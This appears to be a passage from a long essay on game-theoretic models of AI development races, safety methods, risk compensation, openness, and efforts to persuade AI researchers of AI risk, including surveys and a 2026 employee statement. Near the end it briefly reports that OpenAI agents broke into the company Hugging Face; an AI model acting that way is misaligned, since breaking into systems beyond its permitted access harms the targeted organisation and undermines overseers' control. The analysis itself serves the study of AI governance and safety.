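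The extension also implies, uncomfortably, that when *e* = 1 an outsider such as MIRI would do best to give its methods only to the leader. The laggard then gains nothing from losing safely, so it will drop every precaution if that lets it win. The leader's safety therefore depends on its lead and its own costs, not the laggard's. A leader that keeps the method to itself gets the full improvement to 0.4 without giving up any of its lead.

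This advice depends heavily on the assumption that the leader always wins and everyone knows who the leader is. In 2013 an outsider would have had trouble identifying the leader, and OpenAI didn't exist yet.

### When the laggard might win

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Their teams are states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and a lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, it wins with probability

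1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* = 1 and an 88% chance when *m* = 10. As *m* grows, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, and the results approach those of the 2013 model.

The case for giving a safety method only to the leader is weaker when luck helps decide who wins the race. If the laggard has a 45% chance of building the AI, it needs the method too, because its precautions matter almost as much as the leader's.

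Luck also changes how information affects risk. When states can see each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is usually stronger, so openness lowers the risk compared with a race in which each state knows only its own capability, unless the race is very decisive. In their simulated example, with enmity at 0.9, openness stopped lowering the risk at about *m* = 6.

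People who expect a hard takeoff anticipate an extremely decisive race, in which a tiny lead could determine the outcome. They have the most reason to fear openness about capabilities. Someone like Karnofsky, who expected slower progress, could consistently favour more openness.

The paper uses the Cold War to illustrate its model. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans responded by building intercontinental missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik had the opposite effect. It was a public demonstration by a close rival, so it pushed the Americans to hurry. These cases explain the theory well, but they were chosen for that purpose, so they aren't a test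 of it.

In another version of the model, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, as it might if both sides run dangerous tests. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. In the simplest case, where nobody knows anyone's capability and *e* = 1, both sides choose half as much safety if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's.

A large lead isn't always reassuring either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But a capable laggard that badly wants to avoid losing may gamble on an unsafe version. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this with evidence from human players. If desperate laggards are the main danger, a safety method that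 is easy to adopt does the most good when they have it and are willing to use it.

### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Drivers may go faster when they wear a seatbelt. Economists call this risk compensation, and it could happen with AI safety methods too. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a hypothetical breakthrough that can align many AI systems with little loss of performance. Researchers explain it to every company and government, but a few years later the AI systems in use are as dangerous as before.

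To see how this could happen, suppose a company can release a model with a capability score of 100 and a 10% risk of disaster. A new safety method halves the risk to 5%. But it also allows the company to release a model that scores 120 at the old 10% risk. If a rival releases one, the company may have to do the same to keep its customers. (These numbers are invented.)

The extension of the 2013 model has no such effect, because when *k* halves, the leader still gives up 0.2 units of speed but gets twice as much safety. In the model behind the web app, by Trager and four colleagues, a company can instead use the improvement to increase performance, and competition pushes it to do so. In rare cases the total risk rises, though Modeling Cooperation thinks this depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold.

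If companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, they can't gain performance by accepting more risk, so a new safety method makes them safer and competition doesn't cancel the benefit. Under the model, a small safety improvement therefore helps most when companies care little about safety. If they have been holding back out of caution, a small improvement may lead them to stop holding back, and only a large one is sure to help.

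This result is awkward for safety outreach because careful developers, who are the easiest to interest in a safety method, are also the most likely to respond by building something more dangerous. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may have had this effect, if it gave companies the confidence to release more capable models than they otherwise would have. Nobody has measured how much of its benefit was lost as a result.

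According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Paul Christiano uses "safety tax" to mean the extra cost of using an AI that shares human values instead of an equally capable one that doesn't. Lowering this tax can still help despite risk compensation, just as seatbelts save lives even though drivers offset part of the protection by driving less carefully. But risk compensation makes a method's benefit in the laboratory a poor estimate of its benefit in a race.

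### Can rivals slow down together?

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, but real developers can watch each other and slow down or speed up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and both firms rely on the same research, as though they shared all of it. When the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends their profits.

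Each firm can race, or it can pace itself and advance only as fast as safety does. In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time is a constant *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. If both firms pace themselves, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If only one does, it gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival keeps racing.

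When *λ* is below the smaller of these amounts, pacing isn't worth the lost profit, and the firms race. When *λ* is above the larger amount, a firm would rather slow down even if its rival keeps racing. When *λ* is between the two, each firm will race if it expects the other to race and can keep to a safe pace if it expects the other to do so.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.4, faster safety research changes the outcome as follows:

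- *g* = 0.5: the limits are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race
- *g* = 0.7: the limits are 0.3 and 0.6, so they may race or pace themselves
- *g* = 0.9: the limits are 0.1 and 0.2, so constant racing is no longer stable

The best argument in these models for sharing safety methods is that if sharing makes safety research faster, a company loses less by waiting for it. But in the middle range, good research can stop a race only if each firm also believes that the other will hold back. And if the risk rises gradually as capability gets further ahead of safety, racing can remain stable however fast the research goes.

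Secrecy about capabilities makes pacing harder. AI companies use their systems internally before releasing them, so a company can build a lead before its rival notices. In the version of the model that includes this delay, a longer delay makes cheating more attractive. This is the opposite of the 2013 result about information, because firms in this model can punish a cheat by racing, while teams in the 2013 model can't respond to what they see.

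At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms deciding when to stop for good.

If neither firm trusts the other to be rational, both race until there is a disaster. With a moderate amount of trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse. Each firm would prefer to see its rival stop first, and better monitoring means it loses less by waiting. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. So partial openness about capabilities may do less good than either complete openness or none, although the model doesn't establish how fast detection would need to be for real companies.

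*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments that can either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It finds that they might agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. A government has little reason to accept the risk if coming second would do it little harm, but may accept it if it expects the winner to dominate the world. A warning might persuade governments that the risk is real, but it would not reduce their fear of coming second.

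### Warnings that reveal progress

A developer that warns people about its own AI may also tell its rivals how capable that AI is. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders fix the flaws. Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing".

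*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory deciding whether to publish solid evidence that its AI can do something dangerous. Publishing lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory has made a breakthrough and speed up its own research. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. The rival knows this, so it doesn't treat every warning as proof of a breakthrough.

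Whether such warnings do more good than harm depends on why the laboratory issues them. If its only benefit is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory itself, it will issue a warning only when it expects the protection to outweigh the danger from a faster rival. Its warnings will then reduce the risk on average. But publicity or a subsidy can make it worthwhile for the laboratory to issue a warning that does more harm than good.

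In Ding's numerical example, warnings without any reward reduce the chance of an accident by 0.020 percentage points. A modest reward increases the reduction to 0.039 points because more laboratories give warnings. With a large reward, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident rises by 0.077 points. Ding made up the inputs, so the sizes mean little, but the example shows how too large a reward can make accidents more likely.

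A confidential channel to the defenders helps a great deal. When the reward is fairly high, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings if laboratories have no such channel, but after only 8% if they do. Warnings then reduce the risk more than six times as much. Public warnings still reveal just as much about a laboratory's progress. But if the rival sped up after more than 8% of them, advanced laboratories would report only in private, and a public warning would no longer signal enough progress to give the rival a reason to speed up.

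Ding found no evidence that Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI did report starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But it was responding to news of progress, not to a warning. The Singularity Institute had no technical lead, so its own warnings couldn't have revealed one.

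### Which kinds of openness help?

Bostrom (2017) pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that a developer can be open about some things and closed about others, with very different effects on a race. Until about 2015, people in this debate had often talked about openness as a single choice.

Bostrom was most in favour of openness about safety techniques, which he called "unambiguously good" as long as it didn't reveal too much about anything else. In the extended model above, this kind of openness lowers *k*, the cost of safety. He also thought that safety research would benefit more from outside help than other AI research. Developers can easily fool themselves about whether their AI is safe, because they get less objective feedback about that than about whether it works. Outsiders with no stake in the company may also be more willing to work on safety, since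 everyone benefits from it. He admitted that an exceptionally altruistic developer might find outsiders less careful than its own staff.

Openness about code and scientific ideas worried Bostrom more, because it makes the race closer, which in the model means a smaller Δ. He gave the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to install after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead can install it and stay ahead, but if the lead is only a month, a less careful rival would overtake the developer during the installation. The same problem arises with a mechanism that makes the AI run a hundred times slower.

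He thought a developer might avoid the problem by sharing code early and stopping later, since old ideas spread anyway. But if the developer can withdraw its promise to share, the promise won't reassure rivals who fear that the developer will keep the benefits of AGI for itself. OpenAI's founders had privately accepted such a reversal in January 2016.

Bostrom had mixed feelings about openness on capabilities because it would help governments and the public prepare but might also encourage racing. The later models support both points, depending on how decisive the race is and whether rivals can respond to what they learn.

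Openness about goals and governance should make rivals less hostile, which lowers *e*. A company that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to cut corners on safety to beat that rival. Bostrom suggested that developers could own stock in each other or promise to collaborate. But a rival may use what it learns to compete. By Mallaby's account, Musk did this after seeing DeepMind's plans.

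In *Clopen AI*, a response to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, the AI researcher Krakovna (2016) wanted separate rules for different kinds of technical information. She thought papers and data were less dangerous than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper. She also suggested releasing the code that specifies an AI's objective, but not the code for achieving it, so that the public could check the objective. That would be harder with today's large language models, because their behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of data and no short piece of code specifies their goals.

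Bostrom's case for sharing safety techniques is persuasive, but "unambiguously" is too strong. He allowed for techniques that leak other information but not for risk compensation, which can cancel the benefit even of a technique that leaks nothing.

### How well do the models fit AI in 2026?

Developers do face pressure to hurry, as they do in the models. OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a rumour about Anthropic. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. One would expect companies to say this publicly if they would all prefer a slower race but don't want to slow down alone. But a company gives up nothing by saying it, so these statements are weak evidence of what any company would do.

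The assumption of a single finish line fits less well, because several companies now sell powerful AI systems at the same time and any of these systems could cause harm. The original 2023 model is therefore less realistic than the version in which the loser's precautions also matter. Having several such systems also strengthens the case for sharing safety methods widely, because protecting the leader's system does not make the others safe. Someone who still expects a hard takeoff could reply that the finish line exists and nobody has reached it yet.

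These race models also treat leads too simply. The 2013 model fixes each team's capability before the race begins, while a company that falls behind today can raise more money, buy more computers or hire its rival's staff. Companies know a good deal about one another's released AI models and much less about the ones used internally. Their situation therefore falls somewhere between the 2013 model's private-information and public-information versions, and the gap between companies can change before anyone outside notices.

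Safety doesn't always slow development, either. Developers adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback largely because it made their products more useful. In the extended model, a method like that has a *k* of zero or less, so even a company with a tiny lead would use it without being persuaded. The models are more informative about precautions that slow development a lot, such as months of testing before a release.

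The 2013 model assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, and this assumption matters most for warnings. Teams in the model knowingly accept an 80% chance of disaster, so warning them would change nothing. Real developers disagree enormously about the danger. In the model, a developer with a lead of 1 could be completely safe without falling behind, but if it thinks the risk is imaginary, it will see no reason to give up any of that lead for precautions.

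## Can people who build AI for a living be persuaded that it is dangerous?

A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary won't slow down for it, so a warning helps only if it changes the developer's mind. Supporters of the Singularity Institute often explained their lack of success with Upton Sinclair's remark that people rarely understand an idea if they would lose their pay by understanding it. Muehlhauser partly agreed in 2013, though he didn't think persuasion was hopeless. The remark applies mainly to warnings, because a researcher can usually adopt a safety method and keep the job.

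### Money is only one obstacle

An AI researcher who accepts the warning may have to give up a good salary and years of specialised training. A LessWrong commenter also pointed out that the field rewards impressive demonstrations, so researchers who avoid dangerous topics end up in less prestigious jobs, with less influence over the next generation of students. The people who run the field will then mostly be those who rejected the warning, even if none of them is fooling themselves, and better arguments wouldn't fix this.

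Some researchers avoid the subject because of how their colleagues might react rather than because of their pay. In the discussion of *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, someone who had tried to raise large-scale risks at a big technology company's AI lab concluded that most people in the field base moral decisions on social feedback, and that good arguments "don't do much here."

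The institute was also in an awkward position to warn other developers, since it hoped to build an AGI itself. One critic on LessWrong quoted Yudkowsky's prediction about Goertzel's company: "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die." The critic thought most of the field saw the institute as a secretive competitor that disparaged its rivals to win attention and funding.

Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that the AI developers he had spoken to weren't necessarily aware of the problem (Karnofsky and Tallinn).

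Some researchers had heard the argument that AI is dangerous and thought it was wrong. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University who edited the field's journal, debated Muehlhauser in April 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). Wang thought an AGI's goals would depend heavily on its experience, so its education would matter at least as much as its design. He also didn't believe that an AI could improve itself fast enough to get out of control. One of the institute's supporters was dismayed by Wang's low opinion of its arguments. Another answered with the Sinclair quotation and suggested concentrating on students, who would lose less by changing their minds.

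Salary does not explain well why Wang doubted that a hard takeoff was likely. He did have a career in AGI to protect, but Karnofsky, who worked at a charity evaluator and had no such career, doubted it too.

The Sinclair argument also applies to the people who use it. The institute's staff were paid to worry about AI, and their jobs would have been hard to justify if AGI were harmless. Another LessWrong commenter observed that people whose work may do harm rarely believe that it does, so Yudkowsky's confidence in his own work was not much evidence that it did good.

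These explanations make different predictions, so evidence could in principle separate them:

| If the obstacle is | researchers should be more receptive when |
|---|---|
| Not having heard the argument | someone explains it to them |
| Money and career | they are students, have retired or could get a similar job in safety |
| Colleagues' opinions | people they respect speak up first |
| A rival messenger | the same text comes from someone with no AGI project |
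| Honest disagreement | new evidence bears on the premise they reject |

Anonymous surveys also help a little, because researchers who privately agree with the warning but are afraid to say so can admit it in their answers. However, the surveys can't show whether researchers' salaries have affected what they believe.

### The institute's campaign in 2012

Muehlhauser's post *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (June 2012) proposed a campaign of conversations with researchers, introductory papers, short primers and a scholarly wiki. The post was part of a series on what donors could fund to reduce the risk from AI. He wanted to focus on researchers who were both very able and close to AGI, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, the brain-simulation researcher Henry Markram and Shane Legg. Legg was an odd choice, because he already believed AGI was dangerous and was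 building it anyway.

The post originally cited Moshe Looks as a success story, describing him as the head of Google's AGI team and "now quite safety conscious, and a Singularity Institute supporter." Alexander Kruel, a frequent critic of the institute who posted as XiXiDu, replied that Looks had told him in January that he was merely aware of the institute. Kruel also asked whether Looks had said he headed an AGI team at Google. Muehlhauser answered with a link to an update, and the post no longer mentions Looks.

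The claim that Looks had been persuaded had some basis, since he had publicly urged developers to listen to Yudkowsky. But the institute seems to have exaggerated a friendly remark, which was risky when it had persuaded so few people. When another commenter asked the better question of whether Looks had done anything to make his team's work less dangerous, Muehlhauser replied with the same link.

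The institute was also studying scientists who had stopped dangerous research or turned to advocacy, in the hope of finding out what had changed their minds. Muehlhauser gave three examples:

- Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project before the end of the war.
- Paul Berg joined a voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms.
- Michael Michaud resigned from work on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, partly because he thought trying to contact aliens might be dangerous.

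These cases are less encouraging than they look. Rotblat later explained that he had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and left when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, while thousands of other scientists stayed. Michaud was a diplomat, so he wasn't giving up a scientific career.

Paul Berg is the best example of a researcher who was persuaded. In 1971 he was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. He then helped lead the call for a wider pause in 1974 and organised the Asilomar conference the next year, which replaced the pause with safety rules. Berg kept his career and later won a Nobel Prize, so he sacrificed much less than the institute wanted AGI researchers to.

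A study of people who changed course can't show how often warnings work, because it leaves out everyone who heard the same warning and carried on. MIRI later commissioned longer case studies of Leo Szilard and of Asilomar from Katja Grace, who published them in 2015. Szilard had tried to get physicists to keep their results on nuclear chain reactions secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published in 1939 anyway. Szilard and Paul Berg, who helped organize Asilomar, were both respected insiders warning their own fields, yet Szilard still failed at first. MIRI was neither respected nor an insider when it started.

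### Cranks and competitors

One commenter on Muehlhauser's plan thought the institute could do more harm with it than with any other project, by "associating the safety concern with crankery." He warned that people who use complicated ideas they don't fully understand impress only those who understand the ideas even less.

His example was the claim, made by people around the institute, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is the simplest theory that fits the evidence. He objected that a theory must also predict what a particular observer will see, and that picking out this observer among all the worlds brings back the complexity. Carl Shulman agreed that many-worlds gave little advantage on this measure and said the point was already fairly well known on LessWrong. An expert who can't yet judge the argument about AI may well rely on a mistake about physics instead, even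 though it is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

The institute's most dramatic claims probably hurt it too. Another critic accepted that a human-level AI might become superhuman within two years, but Yudkowsky's expectation that this would take weeks or hours sounded crankish to him.

Some commenters thought organisations listen to their customers more than to their competitors, and suggested going to the public instead. Others wanted to start with a few sympathetic researchers, who could then explain how to persuade the rest. In an earlier discussion, someone asked what an eleventh paper could say once ten had told researchers that AGI is dangerous. The reply was that papers could analyse the safety of particular designs, and might persuade people that safety matters without arguing for it. Shulman added that bad but well-publicised work can put outsiders off a young field.

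### Asking the researchers

In 2011 and 2012 Kruel emailed a standard list of questions about AI risk to dozens of researchers and posted their answers on LessWrong. He asked when they expected human-level AI, how quickly it might improve itself and how likely it was to wipe people out. In his interview for the series, Legg put the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI arrives at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", while several others thought the risk was tiny. Kruel chose whom to email and many never replied, so the answers don't show how common each view was in the field. But they show that some prominent researchers were willing to discuss AI risk with a stranger.

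Vael Gates, then at Stanford, tested persuasion more directly by interviewing 97 AI researchers in 2022. Gates recruited most of them from people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, asked for their views and explained arguments for worrying. *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% of AI alignment. The researchers split fairly evenly over the main arguments. Many of those who disagreed expected ordinary testing and development to solve the problem, which is an honest disagreement like Wang's.

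Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The study had no comparison group, and people who agree to an hour-long conversation about the future of AI are probably more open-minded than those who don't. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that an interview changes people's beliefs more easily than what they do at work.

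Gates and Collin Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, then gave 28 researchers a set of introductory texts and asked how much they liked and agreed with each. The favourite was by Jacob Steinhardt, who had argued with Yudkowsky at the 2013 meeting and had since become a machine learning professor. The researchers generally preferred technical texts written by people in their own field, and liked two more philosophical texts, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, the least. This fits the idea that it matters who makes the argument. But the texts also differed in style and content, and 28 people is a small sample. A proper test would give everyone the same text and vary only the author's name.

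Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Germany, discussed AI safety with more than 100 academics. In his 2022 account, they responded better to concrete technical problems than to talk of extinction, and they considered how the subject would affect their careers. He spoke with whoever he happened to meet, so his account is useful as advice but is weak evidence of how academics in general respond.

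### What the surveys found

Grace and her colleagues ran the largest surveys of AI researchers, contacting people who had published at leading conferences. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 people and 352 replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would be extremely bad in the long run, for example by causing human extinction. About half thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. By 2022, when 738 people replied, the share who thought so had risen to 69%, although the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%.

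*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey, had 2,778 respondents. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

These researchers' salaries depended on AI, yet a large share of them still assigned it a chance of disaster that they would presumably not accept when boarding an aeroplane. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Sinclair's remark. Most carried on with their research, so salary may do more to stop people from acting on a warning than from understanding it.

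The answers weren't very stable, though. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. The two questions are so similar that a 69-year difference suggests many people were improvising.

Only about 15% of the researchers invited to take part in the 2023 survey did so, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Of those who replied, 38% gave at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Even if nobody else was that worried, they would make up 5.7% of everyone invited (0.15 × 0.38). If about one in twenty of the people who didn't reply were also that worried, the share would be about 10%.

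Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their views and their knowledge of safety ideas. While 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Explaining the ideas might make these experts worry more, but they may also be unfamiliar with them because they weren't worried enough to read about the subject.

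### A petition from inside the companies

When the institute had convinced only a few AI researchers that AI was dangerous, a LessWrong post suggested asking them to sign a petition about the dangers. The author worried that the petition would attract unwanted publicity.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", some technical and some for governments, in case all the leading developers ever have to slow down together.

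*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a saved copy of the list from that day, which has 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison counted 1,324 signatories by the start of August. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders, among them Dario Amodei, who was sceptical of the institute's ideas in 2011.

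About a quarter of the first-day signatories (267) were anonymous, so many people still saw some risk in signing publicly. But some of the public comments would have astonished the institute in 2012. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophic risks "much more likely." Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do."

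Other signatories were less convinced of the danger or of the case for pacing AI. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the statement's wording because it allowed people with such doubts to sign. The statement calls only for preparation, avoids the words "pause" and "slowdown", and doesn't spell out the worst dangers. Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the same wording as "softpedaling". He said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately.

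So a signature shows that someone thinks AI might soon move too fast for anyone to handle, and that they are willing to say so to a government. It doesn't show that they accept the institute's old warning in full.

The statement is also a fairly gentle test of Sinclair's remark. It asks for the ability to slow every leading company at once, not for an actual slowdown, so signing it doesn't commit anyone to falling behind a rival. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it, no lab can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so their employees could sign it without defying them. A petition asking one company to stop while the others continued would have tested whether employees were willing to give something up.

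### Has the 10% been passed?

In 2013 Muehlhauser had doubted that outreach could yet win over a tenth of the most intelligent AI researchers. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with each company's staff on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
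| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The staff figures include salespeople, recruiters and lawyers, so the share who signed is probably higher among researchers. If a third of the staff are AI researchers and three-quarters of the signatures are theirs (both fractions are guesses), then 821 of 8,753 researchers signed, or 9.4%. The same assumptions give 22% at Anthropic, 7.5% at OpenAI and 4.4% at Google DeepMind.

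By this measure, the three companies together are close to Muehlhauser's 10%, though only Anthropic is clearly past it. If he mainly meant the most eminent researchers, the three companies together have probably passed 10%, since Mowshowitz is right that far more than 4% of the best-known names signed. If belief is enough without a signature, the 2023 survey suggests that the wider field had passed 10% well before anyone wrote the statement.

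### Persuaded or hired?

The signatures might show that AI researchers changed their minds, or only that AI companies hired people who were already worried. Some signatories were clearly worried already. Victoria Krakovna, Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda all worked on AI safety for years before 2026. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had dedicated his career to AGI safety. Carlsmith, who wrote one of the texts that the 28 researchers liked least, signed as an employee of Anthropic.

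The differences between companies also suggest that hiring affects who signs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and its staff signed at about three times OpenAI's rate and five times Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's staff would have supplied 186 signatures instead of 546 if they had signed at OpenAI's rate. The other 360 are about a third of the total in Trask's count. Hiring could explain these extra signatures, but so could the company's culture, since it's easier to sign when the chief executive has signed and colleagues won't think it strange.

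Hiring can't easily explain the others. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that after a decade in AI, the speed of progress had surprised her "again and again" in the last few years. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, said that the models were doing more of this work every month and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wishes they were harder to find. But Chan and Joseph describe the speed of AI's progress and don't mention arguments like the institute's. The statement also appeared about a week after news that an OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, so some people may have signed because of that.

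Asking each signatory when they first became worried and when they joined an AI company would largely settle whether most of them became worried while working there or were already worried when they were hired.

In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer proposed persuading AI researchers of the danger through individual conversations. A critic replied that more than 10,000 people had attended a single machine learning conference in 2019, and that talking to the whole field would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours. He added that several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments without being convinced. Another participant thought fewer than 1,000 people were driving progress, which would make the job much smaller.

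The critic preferred to recruit able students who already cared about the subject. He reasoned that doubling the effort in any field produces roughly the same amount of extra progress. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 300 people work on safety and 100,000 work on making AI more powerful, moving 100 people from the second group to the first increases the safety effort by a third and reduces the effort to make AI more powerful by only 0.1%. Nearly all the benefit comes from having more safety researchers, so it doesn't matter much where they come from.

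If some of those students later joined AI companies and signed the statement, their signatures reflect both hiring and persuasion. Outreach would have persuaded them before they had an AI salary to lose, as the supporter who quoted Sinclair in reply to Wang had hoped.

Persuasion matters less if it doesn't change what people build. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement and went further a few weeks later. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer." OpenAI had by then paused part of its development, but after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model yet, on 3 September.

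## Should outreach wait until the arguments are stronger?

When Muehlhauser suggested in 2013 that outreach to AI researchers might be premature, he did so in a few sentences of a comment thread. A full version of the case for waiting needs about five premises:

- Weak arguments persuade few researchers.
- A failed first attempt makes later attempts harder.
- Outreach takes time and money away from research.
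- The people who will build AGI are not yet in the field.
- Enough time remains to wait.

The case for waiting depends mostly on the claims that failed outreach makes later attempts harder and that outreach takes too much away from research. If neither were true, the institute could try now and try again later, even if early outreach persuaded few people. The case applies mainly to warnings, since nobody can offer developers a safety method that doesn't exist yet.

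### Weak arguments and useful critics

The institute's early reputation is good evidence that weak arguments persuade few people. Soon after Muehlhauser became executive director, a critic told him on LessWrong that essentially no academics thought the institute did high-quality research. A defender replied that the philosopher David Chalmers considered its work on decision theory a major advance, but conceded that admirers like him were a minority. Chalmers was also frustrated that the institute hadn't done more to tell academic philosophers about this work. The decision theory work was apparently good enough, and the institute had waited too long to explain it.

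A group that waits also loses the critics who could improve its arguments. In the same discussion, someone asked Muehlhauser why the institute didn't discuss its strategy in public, as LessWrong had done with decision theory. The questioner pointed out that those debates had produced real progress and a pool of interested people, some of whom became the institute's research associates.

Pei Wang's objections to the institute's warning were equally useful. He told Muehlhauser that most AGI researchers didn't share the definition of intelligence in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, one of the institute's main papers, and that nobody would ever build the kind of AGI the paper described (Muehlhauser and Wang). Whether or not he was right, the institute learned which premise an AGI researcher would attack first. If its staff had polished the paper in private, they might have spent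 years on parts that Wang already accepted.

Muehlhauser had a reasonable answer to this. He expected to learn more about strategy from an hour each with Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom than from four hours writing up his ideas for passing readers. Good criticism requires a lot of background knowledge, so he could get most of it from a few people. But Wang was a critic of this kind, as were Amodei and Steinhardt later, and the institute had to approach people who disagreed with it to hear what they thought. The need for critics is therefore a good reason for early conversations with able opponents, but a weaker one for a large campaign.

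### Does a bad first attempt spoil the next one?

Muehlhauser worried that people without enough background would hear his ideas, decide he was crazy and stop listening. He compared this to the experience of Scott Adams, the creator of *Dilbert*, who had hoped his blog would bring new readers to the comic strip. Instead, people who had enjoyed nine posts and disliked the tenth told Adams they could never read *Dilbert* again.

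Cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, is a more relevant example. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) covers cryonics, molecular nanotechnology and several more successful fields. Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology sought popular attention before doing much technical work, which irritated the scientists whose support they needed most. According to one cryonicist's history, established cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds, kept them out of professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

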